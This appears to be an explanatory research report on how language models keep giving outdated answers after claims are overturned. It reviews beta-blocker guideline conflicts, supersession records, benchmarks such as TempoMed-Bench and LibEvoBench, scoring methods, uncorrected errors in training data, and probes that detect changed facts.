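For decades, American and European guidelines recommended beta-blockers after a heart attack, regardless of how well the patient's heart still pumped. Rossello, Sánchez and colleagues point out in *Effect of beta blocker withholding or withdrawal after myocardial infarction* that most of the supporting trials predate modern treatment, including the routine reopening of blocked arteries.

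Two large trials published in 2025 tested beta-blockers under modern conditions and had different results. REBOOT followed 8,438 patients in Spain and Italy with an ejection fraction above 40%. Deaths, new heart attacks and admissions for heart failure were about as common with beta-blockers as without, at 22.5 and 21.7 per 1,000 patient-years. BETAMI–DANBLOCK followed 5,574 patients in Norway and Denmark with an ejection fraction of at least 40%. Death or a major cardiovascular event occurred in 14.2% of patients on beta-blockers and 16.3% of the others. *Beta Blockers to Improve Post-MI Outcomes in Patients Without HF* (Roten, Mounsey and Paulus, 2026) shows that the difference in BETAMI–DANBLOCK came largely from new heart attacks (5.0% with beta-blockers, 6.7% without), while deaths hardly differed.

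Part of the explanation may be that both trials mixed patients with a normal ejection fraction (50% or more) and patients with a mildly reduced one (40–49%). *Conflicting data support selective approach to beta-blocker use post-MI* (Chapman, 2025) reports a pooled analysis of 1,885 patients in the mildly reduced group, which found that beta-blockers cut deaths, heart attacks and heart failure by 25%. *Beta-Blockers after Myocardial Infarction with Normal Ejection Fraction* (Kristensen et al., 2025) combined 17,801 patients in the normal group from five trials. The same outcomes affected 8.1% of patients with beta-blockers and 8.3% without, according to the British Cardiovascular Society's *B-blockers in patients post MI with preserved EF*.

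According to the American College of Cardiology's *Beta-Blockers Failed to Reduce Death, MI or HF* (2025), the pooled normal group included 4,718 patients from the Nordic trials, which is most of the patients in BETAMI–DANBLOCK. The mildly reduced group therefore cannot easily account for the whole benefit seen there. The Nordic trial also used a different combination of outcomes, and its result was only modestly stronger than chance might produce.

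The official advice for patients with normal pumping still varies:

| Guideline | Advice |
|---|---|
| American, 2025 | Start a beta-blocker within 24 hours unless there is a reason not to; strongest class of recommendation |
| European, 2023 | A beta-blocker should be considered; one class lower |
| English (NICE), 2020 | Offer one for the first year, then consider whether to continue |
| Australian, 2025 | Consider withholding one if doctors have reopened the arteries and other drug treatment is optimal |

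A doctor's blog post, *beta blockers not help if MI and normal LVEF* (2026), quotes the American wording and notes that it does not distinguish by ejection fraction. The English entry follows NB Medical's *beta blockers should they still be a routine part of secondary prevention*, and the Australian entry follows Brieger, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Australian Clinical Guideline for Diagnosing and Managing Acute Coronary Syndromes 2025*. The European society's 2023 advice appears to stand. The society issued new guidelines in August 2026, but the American College of Cardiology's *ESC Releases New Guidelines For Cardiac Rehab, CKD and HF* (2026) lists other subjects.

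Newer evidence does not explain why the Australians narrowed their advice and the Americans did not. The Australian panel considered studies only up to November 2024, and the American guideline also came out before REBOOT reported. On the evidence so far, the change belongs in a record limited to Australia:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Everyone who has had a heart attack should take a beta-blocker |
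| Source | Standard practice for decades |
| Overturned by | The 2025 Australian guideline |
| Effective date | 2025; no exact day |
| Scope | Part of the claim, in Australia: patients with normal pumping, reopened arteries and optimal drug treatment. Patients with impaired pumping should still receive the drugs |
| Kind | Narrowed to "consider withholding", which is not a ban |
| Authority | National Heart Foundation of Australia and the Cardiac Society of Australia and New Zealand |
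| Confidence | High about what the guideline advises; moderate about the treatment, since the panel called its own recommendation weak. Kristensen and colleagues' later analysis supports it |

The American, European and English advice needs separate entries, each with its place and date. Keeping only the newest would not resolve the conflict, because the American and Australian guidelines date from the same year. In an April 2026 article for American family doctors, Roten and colleagues called the evidence mixed and advised following local practice, which a model can do only if it has the patient's location.

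Whether to stop the drug is a separate question from whether to start it. US labels warn against stopping beta-blockers abruptly. The American College of Cardiology's *SMART-DECISION* (2026) reports a South Korean trial of 2,540 stable patients who had taken them for at least a year, in which stopping was no worse than continuing, within the margin the trial allowed. Those patients had no heart failure and an ejection fraction of at least 40%. A model that read "consider withholding" as advice to stop would apply the record to people it does not cover.

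### Doubt without a verdict

A journal that suspects a problem can publish an expression of concern while it investigates. The Retraction Watch database includes these, though less completely than retractions. A record should then mark the claim as questioned, leave its end-of-validity date open and set a review date. The investigation may lead to a retraction, a correction or nothing. Journals can also reverse a retraction, and the database has a category for reinstated papers.

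Records therefore need a version history, so that people can see what a record contained when a model used it. Ahmed and colleagues keep fixed snapshots of their collection and a log of changes.

Psychologists once widely accepted ego depletion, the idea that self-control draws on a limited store that runs down with use. In 2016, 23 laboratories repeated one test of it on more than 2,000 people and found an effect close to zero. No journal had to retract the earlier papers, and some researchers still defend the theory. The authority field for such a claim should be set to "none", and the record should list the evidence on both sides. Whoever keeps the record is making a scientific judgment, and readers should be able to see and dispute it.

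Sometimes a consensus fades without any single event. Most geologists in 1955 thought the continents stayed in place, and by the early 1970s most accepted that they move. No date in between marks the change. For a record of what the field accepted, two dates work better than one:

*accepted for t < t₁; disputed for t₁ ≤ t < t₂; rejected for t ≥ t₂*

Here *t₁* might be 1960 and *t₂* 1970. Both are estimates that another historian might move by several years. They describe what geologists believed, since the continents were moving all along.

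### Changes that nobody announces

Most knowledge changes without an official record. A shop changes its opening hours, a company doubles its staff, or programmers come to prefer a different way of doing a routine task. Even official changes take work to collect. Ahmed and colleagues assembled 317 overturned claims from dated official sources: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in the policies of online platforms. Their software automatically archived only 39 of the 87 medical source pages. If a record is incomplete, people may also take a missing entry as proof that a claim still holds.

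This is a good argument against relying on records alone, but a weak one against keeping them. Outdated answers do some of the most damage when they concern laws, drug recommendations and technical standards, and somebody usually publishes changes to these. Gracia's test with labelled passages showed that models can use such information. A missing entry should mean only that nobody has recorded the claim as overturned.

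Some unannounced changes can still be recorded. Guan and colleagues had one language model compare old and new guidelines and another check the differences it reported. The same method could work on successive versions of a company's terms or a software manual, with each change recorded at lower confidence until a person has checked it.

For the remaining claims, the record keeper can set a date for rechecking, based on how quickly claims of that kind tend to change. A price might need checking after a week and the head of a company after a few months, while the boiling point of water needs no date. Once the date passes, the claim's status changes from "current" to "unknown", which can prompt the model to look it up.

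## Testing whether a model still relies on overturned knowledge

A supersession record can be turned into a test question because it contains both the answer people used to accept and the one that replaced it. Guan and colleagues turned their 721 differences between old and current medical guidelines into a multiple-choice test called TempoMed-Bench. One question describes a 45-year-old Korean woman with high blood sugar, a fatty liver, a waist of 87 cm and a body mass index of 24.2. It asks how to diagnose her under the 2024 guideline of the Korean Society for the Study of Obesity. Her waist measurement confirms that she is obese under that guideline, but she was not obese under the 2022 version because her body mass index was below 25.

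### Writing the questions

Anyone with a set of records can build a similar test. Each question needs the current answer, the old answer, at least two plausible wrong answers (distractors) and "I don't know". The distractors show how much of a result could be guesswork. On TempoMed-Bench, OpenAI's GPT-5 chose the old answer 15.05% of the time and the two distractors together only 2.87%, so random guessing cannot explain most of its outdated answers. A model that had never seen the old advice might still choose it, since specialists once thought it the best option.

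Models can favour an option because of its position, or change their answer when a question is reworded. Guan and colleagues therefore asked each question three times with the options rearranged. *EvolveBench* (Zhu, Liao and colleagues, 2025) tested models on dated facts about countries, companies, athletes and organisations, and worded each question in three ways.

Yes-or-no questions should come in pairs, one stating the current fact and the other a false or outdated one. Nakshatri, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Facts Change*, used such pairs to test models on facts about cloud computing services and disease outbreaks. Google's small Gemma 3 4B would have looked well informed on the true statements alone, since it agreed with about 81% of them, but it also agreed with 63% of the false ones.

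The test also needs controls, which are questions about claims that never changed. When GPT-5-mini had to answer in its own words, it was right on 29.6% of the changed facts about Amazon's cloud services and 55.4% of the unchanged ones. The change can account for that gap of about 26 points, but much of the model's difficulty was with the subject itself. This comparison works only if the controls are as obscure as the facts that changed.

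Every question should state its as-of date, and a second version should give an earlier date for which the old answer is right. The tester then runs the set twice, once closed-book and once with search.

Testers should report results separately for changes that came before and after the model's training cutoff. Nakshatri and colleagues worked out the right answers for each model's cutoff. TempoMed-Bench does not make this adjustment, and its newest guidelines date from 2026, after GPT-5's release. Outdated advice is equally bad for a patient in both cases, but a developer needs to know whether the model failed to use a guideline published before its cutoff or the guideline came out later.

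### What each answer means

Once each answer has a validity interval, a program can sort the replies. For the question "Who was the UK's prime minister on 1 August 2024?", "Keir Starmer" is correct. "Rishi Sunak" is out of date, because Starmer replaced him in July 2024, and "Andy Burnham" is too recent, because he did not take office until 2026.

| Outcome | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The answer's interval includes the as-of date | Keir Starmer |
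| Stale recall | Its interval had already ended | Rishi Sunak |
| Anachronism | Its interval had not yet begun | Andy Burnham |
| Confabulation | It was never right | Jeremy Corbyn |
| Declined | The model says it doesn't know | "I don't know" |
| Invalid | The reply contains no usable answer | A blank reply |

Answers that repeat a misprint that has since been corrected need one more label. For example, a model that says drivers' records must be kept for one year is repeating the error in the French version of the EU directive. The answer was never right, but the model did not make it up, so "repeated error" describes it better than "confabulation".

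Researchers define these categories differently, so comparing two studies requires checking their definitions first. Elbadry and colleagues use "anachronism" when a model names an earlier office holder even though the correct one took over before its training cutoff. In the table above, that is stale recall. They use "stale recall" only when the office changed hands after the cutoff and the model's answer was already out of date when training ended.

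Separating stale recall from confabulation greatly changes the results. Elbadry and colleagues asked Llama-2, an older open model, about offices and companies that had changed hands after its training data ended. Of its 1,219 wrong answers, 355 (29%) named a real former holder, and the other 864 matched nobody on the list. For the newer Gemma 2 9B, almost half of the wrong answers named a former holder. The matching software counted ambiguous names as no match, so the share of confabulation may be somewhat too high. Even so, calling every wrong answer about a changed fact "outdated" would greatly exaggerate how often these small models rely on old knowledge.

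### Counting refusals

The simplest score is the percentage of all questions on which a model gave the old answer. It can mislead, because a model that refuses to answer will also give few outdated answers. A second measure leaves out everything except the old and current answers:

*stale share = old ÷ (old + current)*

For GPT-5 on TempoMed-Bench, this is 15.05 ÷ (15.05 + 70.69) = 15.05 ÷ 85.74, or 18%. For the older GPT-4o, it is 7.59 ÷ 52.54, or 14%.

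| Model | Current answer | Old answer | Declined | Stale share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.7% | 15.1% | 2.5% | 18% |
| GPT-4.1 | 71.1% | 16.9% | 0% | 19% |
| GPT-4o | 45.0% | 7.6% | 36.7% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 46.3% | 15.9% | 31.6% | 26% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.9% | 25.3% | 5.6% | 32% |

The remaining answers were distractors or invalid replies. GPT-4o looks twice as good as GPT-5 on the simple count, but the two are close on the stale share, and GPT-4o gave the current answer far less often. Qwen2.5 14B and GPT-5 have almost the same simple count, but Qwen answered fewer questions, and a larger share of its answers were out of date.

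The stale share can be misleading when a model declines many questions. GPT-4o declined 37%, and it may have declined the ones it was most likely to get wrong. These figures don't show how it would have answered them. A report of such a test should therefore give the current, old and declined percentages alongside the stale share.

It should also give the sampling error. For a percentage *p* measured on *n* questions, the usual 95% margin is:

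*margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)*

An outdated rate of 15% on 400 questions has a margin of error of about ±3.5 points. With TempoMed-Bench's 721 questions, the margin for the same rate is ±2.6 points. Asking each question three times narrows the margin less than tripling the number of questions would, because a model tends to answer the same question the same way. GPT-5 and GPT-4o differ in stale share by about 3 points, but the margin on that difference is nearly 5 points, so the test does not show that either is better on this measure.

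Small subgroups are worse. A 15% rate on the 60 software claims in Ahmed and colleagues' collection would have a margin of ±9 points.

The formula does not account for mistakes in the questions. Language models extracted the guideline differences for TempoMed-Bench, checked them and wrote the questions, so some items may contain errors that a doctor would have caught.

### Asking about the past

To test historical knowledge, Guan and colleagues kept each patient's case the same but replaced the current guideline's year with the older one's. For the Korean patient, this changes the right answer from obese to not obese. The models' accuracy on the historical versions was 25% to 54% of their accuracy on the current ones.

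In one comparison, GPT-5 answered 79.7% of the current questions and 37.7% of the historical ones correctly. GPT-4.1 scored 78.1% and 27.4%. A model that ignored the year would give the same answer to both versions of a question, so it would get the historical version right only when it gave the old answer to the current one. In the main test, GPT-5 gave the old answer 15.1% of the time and GPT-4.1 did so 16.9% of the time. Both models scored higher than that on the historical questions, so they made some use of the year, though GPT-4.1 did not make much. These baselines are rough because both models scored higher on the current questions here than in the main test.

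This failure matters to anyone reviewing an old decision. A doctor who did not diagnose the Korean patient as obese in 2022 was following the guideline of the time, and a model that applied the 2024 rule would wrongly label the doctor's decision a mistake.

Searching helped less than one might expect. Guan and colleagues gave the models ToolUniverse, a set of tools for searching medical databases, or ran them inside Biomni, an agent for biomedical research. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points:

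| Model and tool | Current guidelines | Historical guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with ToolUniverse | +5.6 | +14.1 |
| GPT-5 with Biomni | −3.2 | +5.9 |
| GPT-4.1 with ToolUniverse | −1.2 | +3.6 |
| GPT-4.1 with Biomni | +1.1 | +2.2 |

Most of these changes are small enough to be chance. The 14-point gain is too large to be chance, but it brought GPT-5 to only 51.9% on the historical questions. The tools tested were off-the-shelf, and a system built to find the guideline in force on a given date might do much better.

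Guan and colleagues also asked models whether they agreed with an old and a new recommendation for each year from 2000 to 2026. To answer perfectly, a model had to switch from the old recommendation to the new one in the year the guideline changed. The reported percentages imply that there were 55 cases, and that GPT-5 answered perfectly in 2 of them and GPT-4.1 in 1. In 43 cases, GPT-5's answers wavered without any clear pattern.

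That test is very strict. Each case requires 54 answers, so a model with an independent 98% chance of getting each one right would complete only about a third of the cases without an error. The ideal pattern also requires the model to endorse the old recommendation in every year before the update, including years before the old guideline existed, so a model that correctly said no for those years would fail.

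EvolveBench uses simpler facts. GPT-4o named the right holder for 72% of questions that gave a single date and 76% of those that gave the start and end of the person's term. Models averaged about 80% on questions about heads of state, 56% on companies, 43% on athletes and 26% on organisations. A test made up only of presidents and prime ministers would therefore make a model look better than it is.

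Zhu and colleagues also asked questions that nobody can answer, such as who was president of the United States in 1712 or would be in 2050. Llama 3 8B declined only 2% of the questions about the future. Qwen2.5 7B declined 98%, but it answered only a third of the ordinary questions about dated facts correctly. A test therefore needs to score how often a model answers "unknown" separately from how accurately it answers questions about the past.

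### What guessing would score

Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, updates many of its reviews as new trials appear. *Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) collects 512 questions on which a later review changed the verdict. In 2011, for example, the reviewers said that large, well-designed trials were still needed to show whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary infections in children. By 2019 they had concluded that the drugs may reduce the risk.

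Eight models labelled each claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. They gave the outdated verdict for 32% to 41% of the questions.

A random guess would match the outdated verdict a third of the time, because for every question one label is current, one is outdated and one is neither. Always giving the same answer could also produce similar figures. "Not enough information" was the outdated verdict for 237 of the 512 questions, so a model that always chose it would give the outdated verdict 46% of the time. A model that always chose "supported" would do so 30% of the time. The results alone therefore do not show that the models had memorised the old verdicts.

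The models' explanations are better evidence. Vladika and colleagues read many of them and found that reliance on outdated studies was the most common reason for a wrong label. Some explanations cited decade-old Cochrane reviews. People also checked all 512 verdicts by hand, so errors in them are unlikely to explain the result.

### Retracted papers

In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Mike Thelwall tested three open models on 161 retracted papers that had received unusually wide attention on social media. Journals had retracted all of them at least nine months before the models' training cutoffs, but the models classified 82% to 88% as not retracted.

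The prompt may explain part of this, because it supplied the title and abstract and told the models to answer from them. The models often replied that the text contained no sign of a retraction, so they may have searched the abstract instead of drawing on what they had learned. It would be fairer to also ask them, without providing the abstract, what has happened to the paper since publication.

All three models recognised the same 14 papers as retracted. If they had guessed independently at the same rates, they would have agreed on fewer than one paper on average, so the correct answers were not lucky guesses. But when a model explained a retraction in detail, it usually got the details wrong.

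Thelwall used 34,070 unretracted papers from eight journals as controls. False alarms were rare, but when the models received the full text, almost half of their replies were missing or in the wrong format. Invalid answers therefore need their own row in the results.

In one false alarm, a model wrote a complete retraction notice for a sound mathematics paper, with the wrong journal name and an accusation that the authors had copied text, equations and figures from earlier work. Anyone who received this notice in reply to an ordinary question might well believe it.

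The controls were also ordinary papers, while the retracted ones were famous. A better comparison would include famous papers that were criticized but never retracted, since a model might confuse criticism with retraction.

The test should include a question about whether a paper was retracted and another about the finding itself, because a model could answer the first correctly and still repeat the finding when asked the second. For the retracted superconductor paper, the questions would be whether *Nature* withdrew it and whether the compound is a superconductor.

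### Software that changes with each version

Programmers use libraries of ready-made code by calling functions, each of which accepts certain inputs, known as parameters. New versions of a library add functions, remove them or change their parameters. Since many projects stay on an older version for years, the version number takes the place of the as-of date.

*LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) contains more than 120,000 test items about 29 versions of three Python libraries used in science and machine learning. The model must fill in a missing function call, name a function from its description, or list a function's parameters. Functions that stayed the same in every version serve as controls.

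| Model | Unchanged functions | Changed functions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 92.0% | 86.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3% | 86.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 82.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 80.2% | 68.9% |

Every model did worse on functions that had changed. When models had to fill in a missing call, describing the function raised accuracy by 10 to 20 points. Adding the library version often changed their answers but did not raise accuracy further.

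Cipollone and colleagues call an answer anachronistic if it belongs to any other version, earlier or later. Such answers were rare when models had to choose a function, because the models fell back on common functions that exist in most versions. They were more frequent, at roughly 6% to 14%, when models had to list the parameters. Between 7% and 42% of the parameters the models listed appeared in no version the researchers checked, though a few may still work. Earlier studies had counted how often models suggest deprecated functions, but their categories did not distinguish individual answers that mixed up versions from those that were invented.

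The accuracy gap between changed and unchanged functions reflects more than outdated knowledge, because the changed group includes new functions, and models have seen fewer examples of those. Accuracy on the changed group fell most for the newest versions. Relying on outdated knowledge is still a practical problem, because the resulting code often runs without an error message and gives neither the programmer nor a coding agent a reason to check the documentation.

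The models had no tools in these tests and no extra time to reason. In a follow-up with three models on one library, reasoning raised the scores, but the gap widened at the same rate from version to version.

### Grading answers in the model's own words

People don't usually give a chatbot a list of options when they ask it a question. Nakshatri and colleagues asked models about the same changed facts with and without answer options. The models answered 53% to 76% of the questions correctly when given options, but only 12% to 51% when they had to answer in their own words. Without options, 23% to 54% of their answers were outdated.

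After a model gave an outdated answer in its own words, it often picked the current answer from a list of options. This happened in 32% of such cases for disease outbreaks, 41% for Microsoft's cloud services and 45% for Amazon's. Some of these picks were probably lucky guesses, but a multiple-choice score is still likely to overstate how often a user would get the current answer.

Free-form answers take longer to grade, and some questions have more than one current answer. For example, when a cloud service adds a second way to read users' data, the first may still work. An answer that mentions only the first is incomplete, but it does not rely on overturned knowledge. A test of overturned knowledge should leave out such questions or grade them separately.

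Nakshatri and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 sort each reply into current, outdated or incorrect, using the current and earlier answers as a key. A check against human judgment put its accuracy at about 96%. Even a judge this good can distort a low rate. Suppose 15% of answers are really outdated, and the judge mislabels 4% of the outdated answers and 4% of the others. The measured rate is then:

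*0.15 × 0.96 + 0.85 × 0.04 = 0.178*

The test would report almost 18%.

Plain agreement with people can also hide a useless judge. If 85 of 100 answers are current, a judge that calls every answer current agrees with a careful human 85% of the time and finds no outdated answers at all. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

*κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)*

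Here the observed agreement and the agreement expected by chance are both 0.85, so kappa is 0. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement. In *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence*, Tan, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 56 clinicians check an automatic judge of medical conversations and reported kappas of 0.62 to 0.84, depending on the task. A smaller project could have two people grade a few hundred replies, including plenty that the judge labeled outdated, without showing them the judge's labels.

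The answer key also needs checking, because it can go out of date. *When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem. From 20 July onwards, a key written in June 2026 would wrongly reject Andy Burnham as the current prime minister. The test stays usable if the tester generates the key from dated records each time.

### From test scores to real use

A model may know a recommendation and still not apply it. Tan and colleagues tested eight models on recommendations from clinical guidelines published since 2015. The models recognised 71% to 90% of the recommendations when these appeared in a conversation, but followed only 22% to 63% when giving the advice themselves. GPT-5 recognised 79% and followed 63%. This suggests that a good multiple-choice score on a new guideline is weak evidence of what a model would tell a patient, though Tan and colleagues did not test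 overturned advice.

Closed-book scores also don't measure how well a product that searches the web answers questions. Its answers depend on when it searches, what it finds and how the model uses the results. Only testing the product itself can measure this, and the test has to be repeated because the answers can change from day to day. Full Fact's ten weeks of daily questions are closer to this than any of the tests described here.

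The rates also apply only to overturned claims. If 2% of users' questions touched such a claim and the model gave the old answer to 15% of those, 0.3% of all its answers would be outdated. The 2% is an illustration. The real figure would depend on the users, and would probably be much higher for a tax adviser than for someone asking about ancient history.

The tests also count every outdated answer equally. An outdated limit on a cloud service might waste an hour of a programmer's time, while an outdated drug recommendation could injure a patient. None of these studies checked whether people acted on the answers and what happened as a result, which researchers would need to know to measure harm.

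## Why models state old claims with confidence

A language model learns by predicting its training text, so it learns best what that text repeats most. By the time someone overturns a claim, people may have been repeating it for years. The correction starts with no copies, and few people who wrote down the old claim go back to change it.

### Old text without its correction

A legal training dataset still contained 95.5% of the EU-law errors that Gracia could look for in it. The dataset contains each act as the EU first published it, while the EU issues corrections as separate documents, called corrigenda. Gracia checked the identification numbers of 337,204 documents in the dataset, and none was a corrigendum.

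Many of these errors are minor. In a random sample of 100 corrections, 46 changed the meaning of a rule, a figure, a cross-reference, the responsible authority or the rule's scope. Scope is the most debatable category, and without it the count falls to 20. One serious error was in the Italian version of a 2014 directive on company reporting, which covered companies with an average headcount "equal to 500". Read literally, that excludes nearly every large company. The correction changed it to more than 500.

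Corrections also spread poorly across the open web. Gracia searched a sample of English web pages for 2,321 verified errata to internet standards. For 60 of them, the faulty passage appeared on pages crawled more than a month after someone reported the error. The corrected text appeared for only 2 of those 60. The sample is about 1/150 of the full collection, which probably contains many more faulty copies. But the count drops from 60 to 2 if each erratum is dated by its last update instead of by when it was reported.

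Gracia searched peS2o, a scientific collection, for 38,422 retracted papers and found about a third of them, including 48% of those in health and biology. New work also continues to cite retracted papers. Of 397 chosen at random, 212 were cited by at least one work published a year or more after the retraction. Half of the 397 had at most one of these late citations, while a single paper received 637 of the 2,210. Gracia confirmed how 24 of the later works used the retracted paper, and found that 15 relied on its results and none mentioned the retraction. These are only examples, because that part of the study failed its own quality check.

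Gracia preregistered the study, recording a plan and a prediction for each step before running it. Timestamps in the Bitcoin blockchain let outsiders check the order of events, though for three steps the timestamp came a few minutes after the first results. The published record includes six failed controls. The first version of the search behind the 95.5% figure was right in only 24 of 30 test cases. Gracia then required longer matching passages, and the new rule was right in all 30 new cases, but Gracia made this change after the first results were in.

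The matching of retracted papers failed its control too, with 25 correct out of 30. Here Gracia kept the rule, checked 150 more matches, found 145 correct, and scaled down the raw count:

*12,651 × 145 ÷ 150 ≈ 12,229*

Anthropic's AI model Claude did the reading and most of the checking, so both could contain the same mistakes. Gracia co-founded Loxyn, which sells knowledge tools to businesses and developed the instrument used in the study. The data and the individual readings are public, so others can repeat the work.

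### What the models answered

In a closed-book test, Gracia asked five open models 59 questions each. Of the 295 answers, 57 gave the erroneous version, 70 gave the corrected one and 168 gave neither. Only one answer stated that the model did not know. The short prompt encouraged the models to answer, which may partly explain this.

Larger models did no better. Among answers that committed to one version, the smallest model, with 7 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers), gave the erroneous version 45% of the time, and the largest, with 235 billion, gave it 50% of the time. The error rate was 53% for corrections to a rule's scope and 32% for other corrections.

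The models agreed with one another too often for their answers to be random, even though the overall rate of 45% is close to that of a coin toss. All five gave the erroneous version on three questions and the corrected version on six. They gave 127 committed answers in total, so at most 25 questions can have received five. Five coins land the same way one time in sixteen, so chance would produce only one or two unanimous questions, rather than nine. On one of the nine, about plastics that touch food, all five models answered that a certain safety test was optional, as in the original text, although the corrected text makes it mandatory.

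The models may have agreed because they learned from the same text. They may also have picked the answer that sounded more natural, which would sometimes be the wrong one. Gracia asked no control questions about passages that the EU never corrected, so the results cannot separate the effect of the errors from the models' general weakness on obscure law.

The test that showed models both versions side by side has a similar problem. Without labels, the four larger models chose the second passage 82% to 95% of the time. When Gracia swapped the passages, they chose the same version in only 44 of 236 pairs. A model that always picks the second passage scores 50%, so the overall score of 53% mostly reflects this preference for the second passage. Once each passage carried a date and a label, the same four models chose the same version in both orders in 235 of 236 pairs.

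Before they saw the labels, the models may have learned neither version, or they may have learned both with nothing to distinguish them. A model can treat an old claim and its replacement as true at the same time.

Gracia tried to trace such errors to the training data by comparing a legal model with the general model it was built from on 1,602 passages. The legal model assigned a higher probability to the erroneous version than to the corrected one in 53.0% of cases, and the general model did so in 54.6%. One possible reason for the null result is that the general model had already been trained on many of the same acts from the web.

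### Cutoffs that differ by subject

A model's knowledge can end at different dates for different sources or topics, even if the model has a single training cutoff. In *Dated Data* (2024), Cheng, Marone and colleagues introduced the idea of an effective cutoff to describe this. They measured how well models predicted successive versions of the same Wikipedia articles. The version a model predicts best indicates roughly how recent its knowledge of that source is.

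The effective cutoff often differed from the one the developer announced. New collections of web pages contained many old pages, and deduplication software missed older copies that differed slightly from newer ones. Guan and colleagues' medical test is consistent with this, since accuracy declined gradually instead of dropping at the cutoff.

The models in *Dated Data* are long out of date, but developers still report uneven cutoffs. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026), the model's cutoff is March 2026, but its knowledge of some domains may stop at January 2025. The document does not list those domains, so a user asking about beta-blocker trials published in 2025 cannot tell which date applies.

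Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* defines a model's "reliable" cutoff as "the date through which the model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable". Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, has a reliable cutoff of February 2025, while Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* says its training data ends in July 2025. The dates for the newer models come from Anthropic's *Models overview* and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

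| Model | Stated cutoff | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 | June 2026 | Same date for all four |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | June 2026 | Training data and reliable knowledge end in the same month |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | July 2025 | Reliable knowledge ends in February 2025 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | One date for all subjects |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026 | January 2025 in some domains |

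Choosing between one company's models can matter as much as choosing between companies. In September 2026, the Claude models in Anthropic's comparison had reliable knowledge cutoffs ranging from February 2025 to June 2026. Someone using a product built on one of these models may not know which model it uses.

Even a precise date for each subject would only be a rough guide, because models miss some corrections made before that date, as they did with the retracted papers. A model may also have learned some later facts if its training data included newer text.

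### Why an outdated answer can look certain

Before a model writes each token (a word or piece of a word), it gives every possible next token a probability. Many methods for catching wrong answers use these probabilities. If the probability is spread over many tokens, the model is uncertain, and software can warn the user or run a search.

Entropy measures that spread:

*H = −Σ p × ln(p)*

The sum runs over all possible words, and *p* is the probability of each. If one name has a probability of 95% and another has 5%, the entropy is about 0.2. If ten names have 10% each, it is about 2.3.

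Low entropy in a model's output mostly shows that the training text strongly favored one answer. If thousands of articles named Thomas Tuchel as coach of Paris Saint-Germain and few mentioned a successor, a model can name Tuchel with high confidence years after the club dismissed him. Those articles may be good evidence that he once held the job, but they can't establish that he still does.

Some simple arithmetic shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose a model is 95% sure who coached a club at its cutoff, and that this is the right degree of confidence. Suppose also that coaches leave at a steady rate and stay two years on average. The chance that the answer still holds *t* years later is:

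*0.95 × e^(−t ÷ 2)*

After one year, the chance that the fact still holds is 58%. For the owner of a company, assuming ownership lasts 20 years on average, it is still 90%. These averages are made up, but a model would need to discount old facts in some similar way to be suitably unsure about the present. Ordinary training gives it little reason to learn this, because the text it has to predict already exists.

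Asking a model the same question several times does little to reveal outdated knowledge. Semantic entropy compares several answers to one question and treats disagreement in meaning as a sign of uncertainty. Elbadry and colleagues point out that a model with an outdated fact tends to give the same outdated answer every time, so the method rates that answer as reliable.

In their measurements, average entropy was 1.12 for correct answers about unchanged facts, 1.99 for outdated answers and 2.93 for confabulations. Outdated answers were therefore less certain than correct ones on average, but 31% of them were more certain than the typical correct answer. An alarm set at the 80th percentile of entropy missed 55% of the outdated answers.

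### A probe for facts that have changed

Elbadry and colleagues looked for a better signal inside the models. They collected 3,511 questions about who leads a government, coaches a team, chairs an organisation or owns a company. They put these to six open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters and training cutoffs between September 2022 and June 2024.

For each model, they labelled a question "drifted" if the right answer for the year in the question became correct only after that model's training cutoff. The model's own answer did not affect the label. A question about a prime minister who took office in 2023 is drifted for Llama-2, whose data ends in 2022, but not for Gemma 2, whose data runs to June 2024.

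A language model processes text in a series of layers. Each layer represents a word as a list of numbers, called activations. The researchers saved the activations at the start of each answer and trained a linear probe on them. This is a simple formula that multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

*score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b*

Here each *h* is an activation, each *w* is a learned weight, and *b* is a constant. A high score means the probe classifies the fact as changed. The researchers trained the probe on 80% of the facts and tested it on the other 20%.

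The first results were too good because a probe could do well just by detecting the year in the question. If a question is about 2014, for example, its answer cannot have changed after the model's cutoff. Keeping only questions about years after each model's cutoff lowered the scores by 0.07 on average.

The scores are AUROC values. AUROC is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen changed fact higher than a randomly chosen unchanged one. Suppose two changed facts score 3.1 and 0.4, and three unchanged facts score 0.9, −0.5 and −2.0. The changed fact scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of one changed and one unchanged fact, so the AUROC is 5 ÷ 6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

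The drift probe scored between 0.83 and 0.95, depending on the model. These are the averages over all six models for the probe and some of the alternatives:

| Method | What it measures | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | Spread of the word probabilities | 0.53 |
| Semantic entropy | Disagreement among ten answers | 0.54 |
| Semantic entropy probe | The same disagreement, estimated from activations | 0.57 |
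| SAPLMA | Activations linked to true and false statements | 0.53 |
| CCS | A true-or-false signal found without labels | 0.54 |
| SAPLMA-style probe trained on drift labels | Activations linked to changed facts | 0.82 |
| Drift probe | Activations linked to changed facts | 0.89 |

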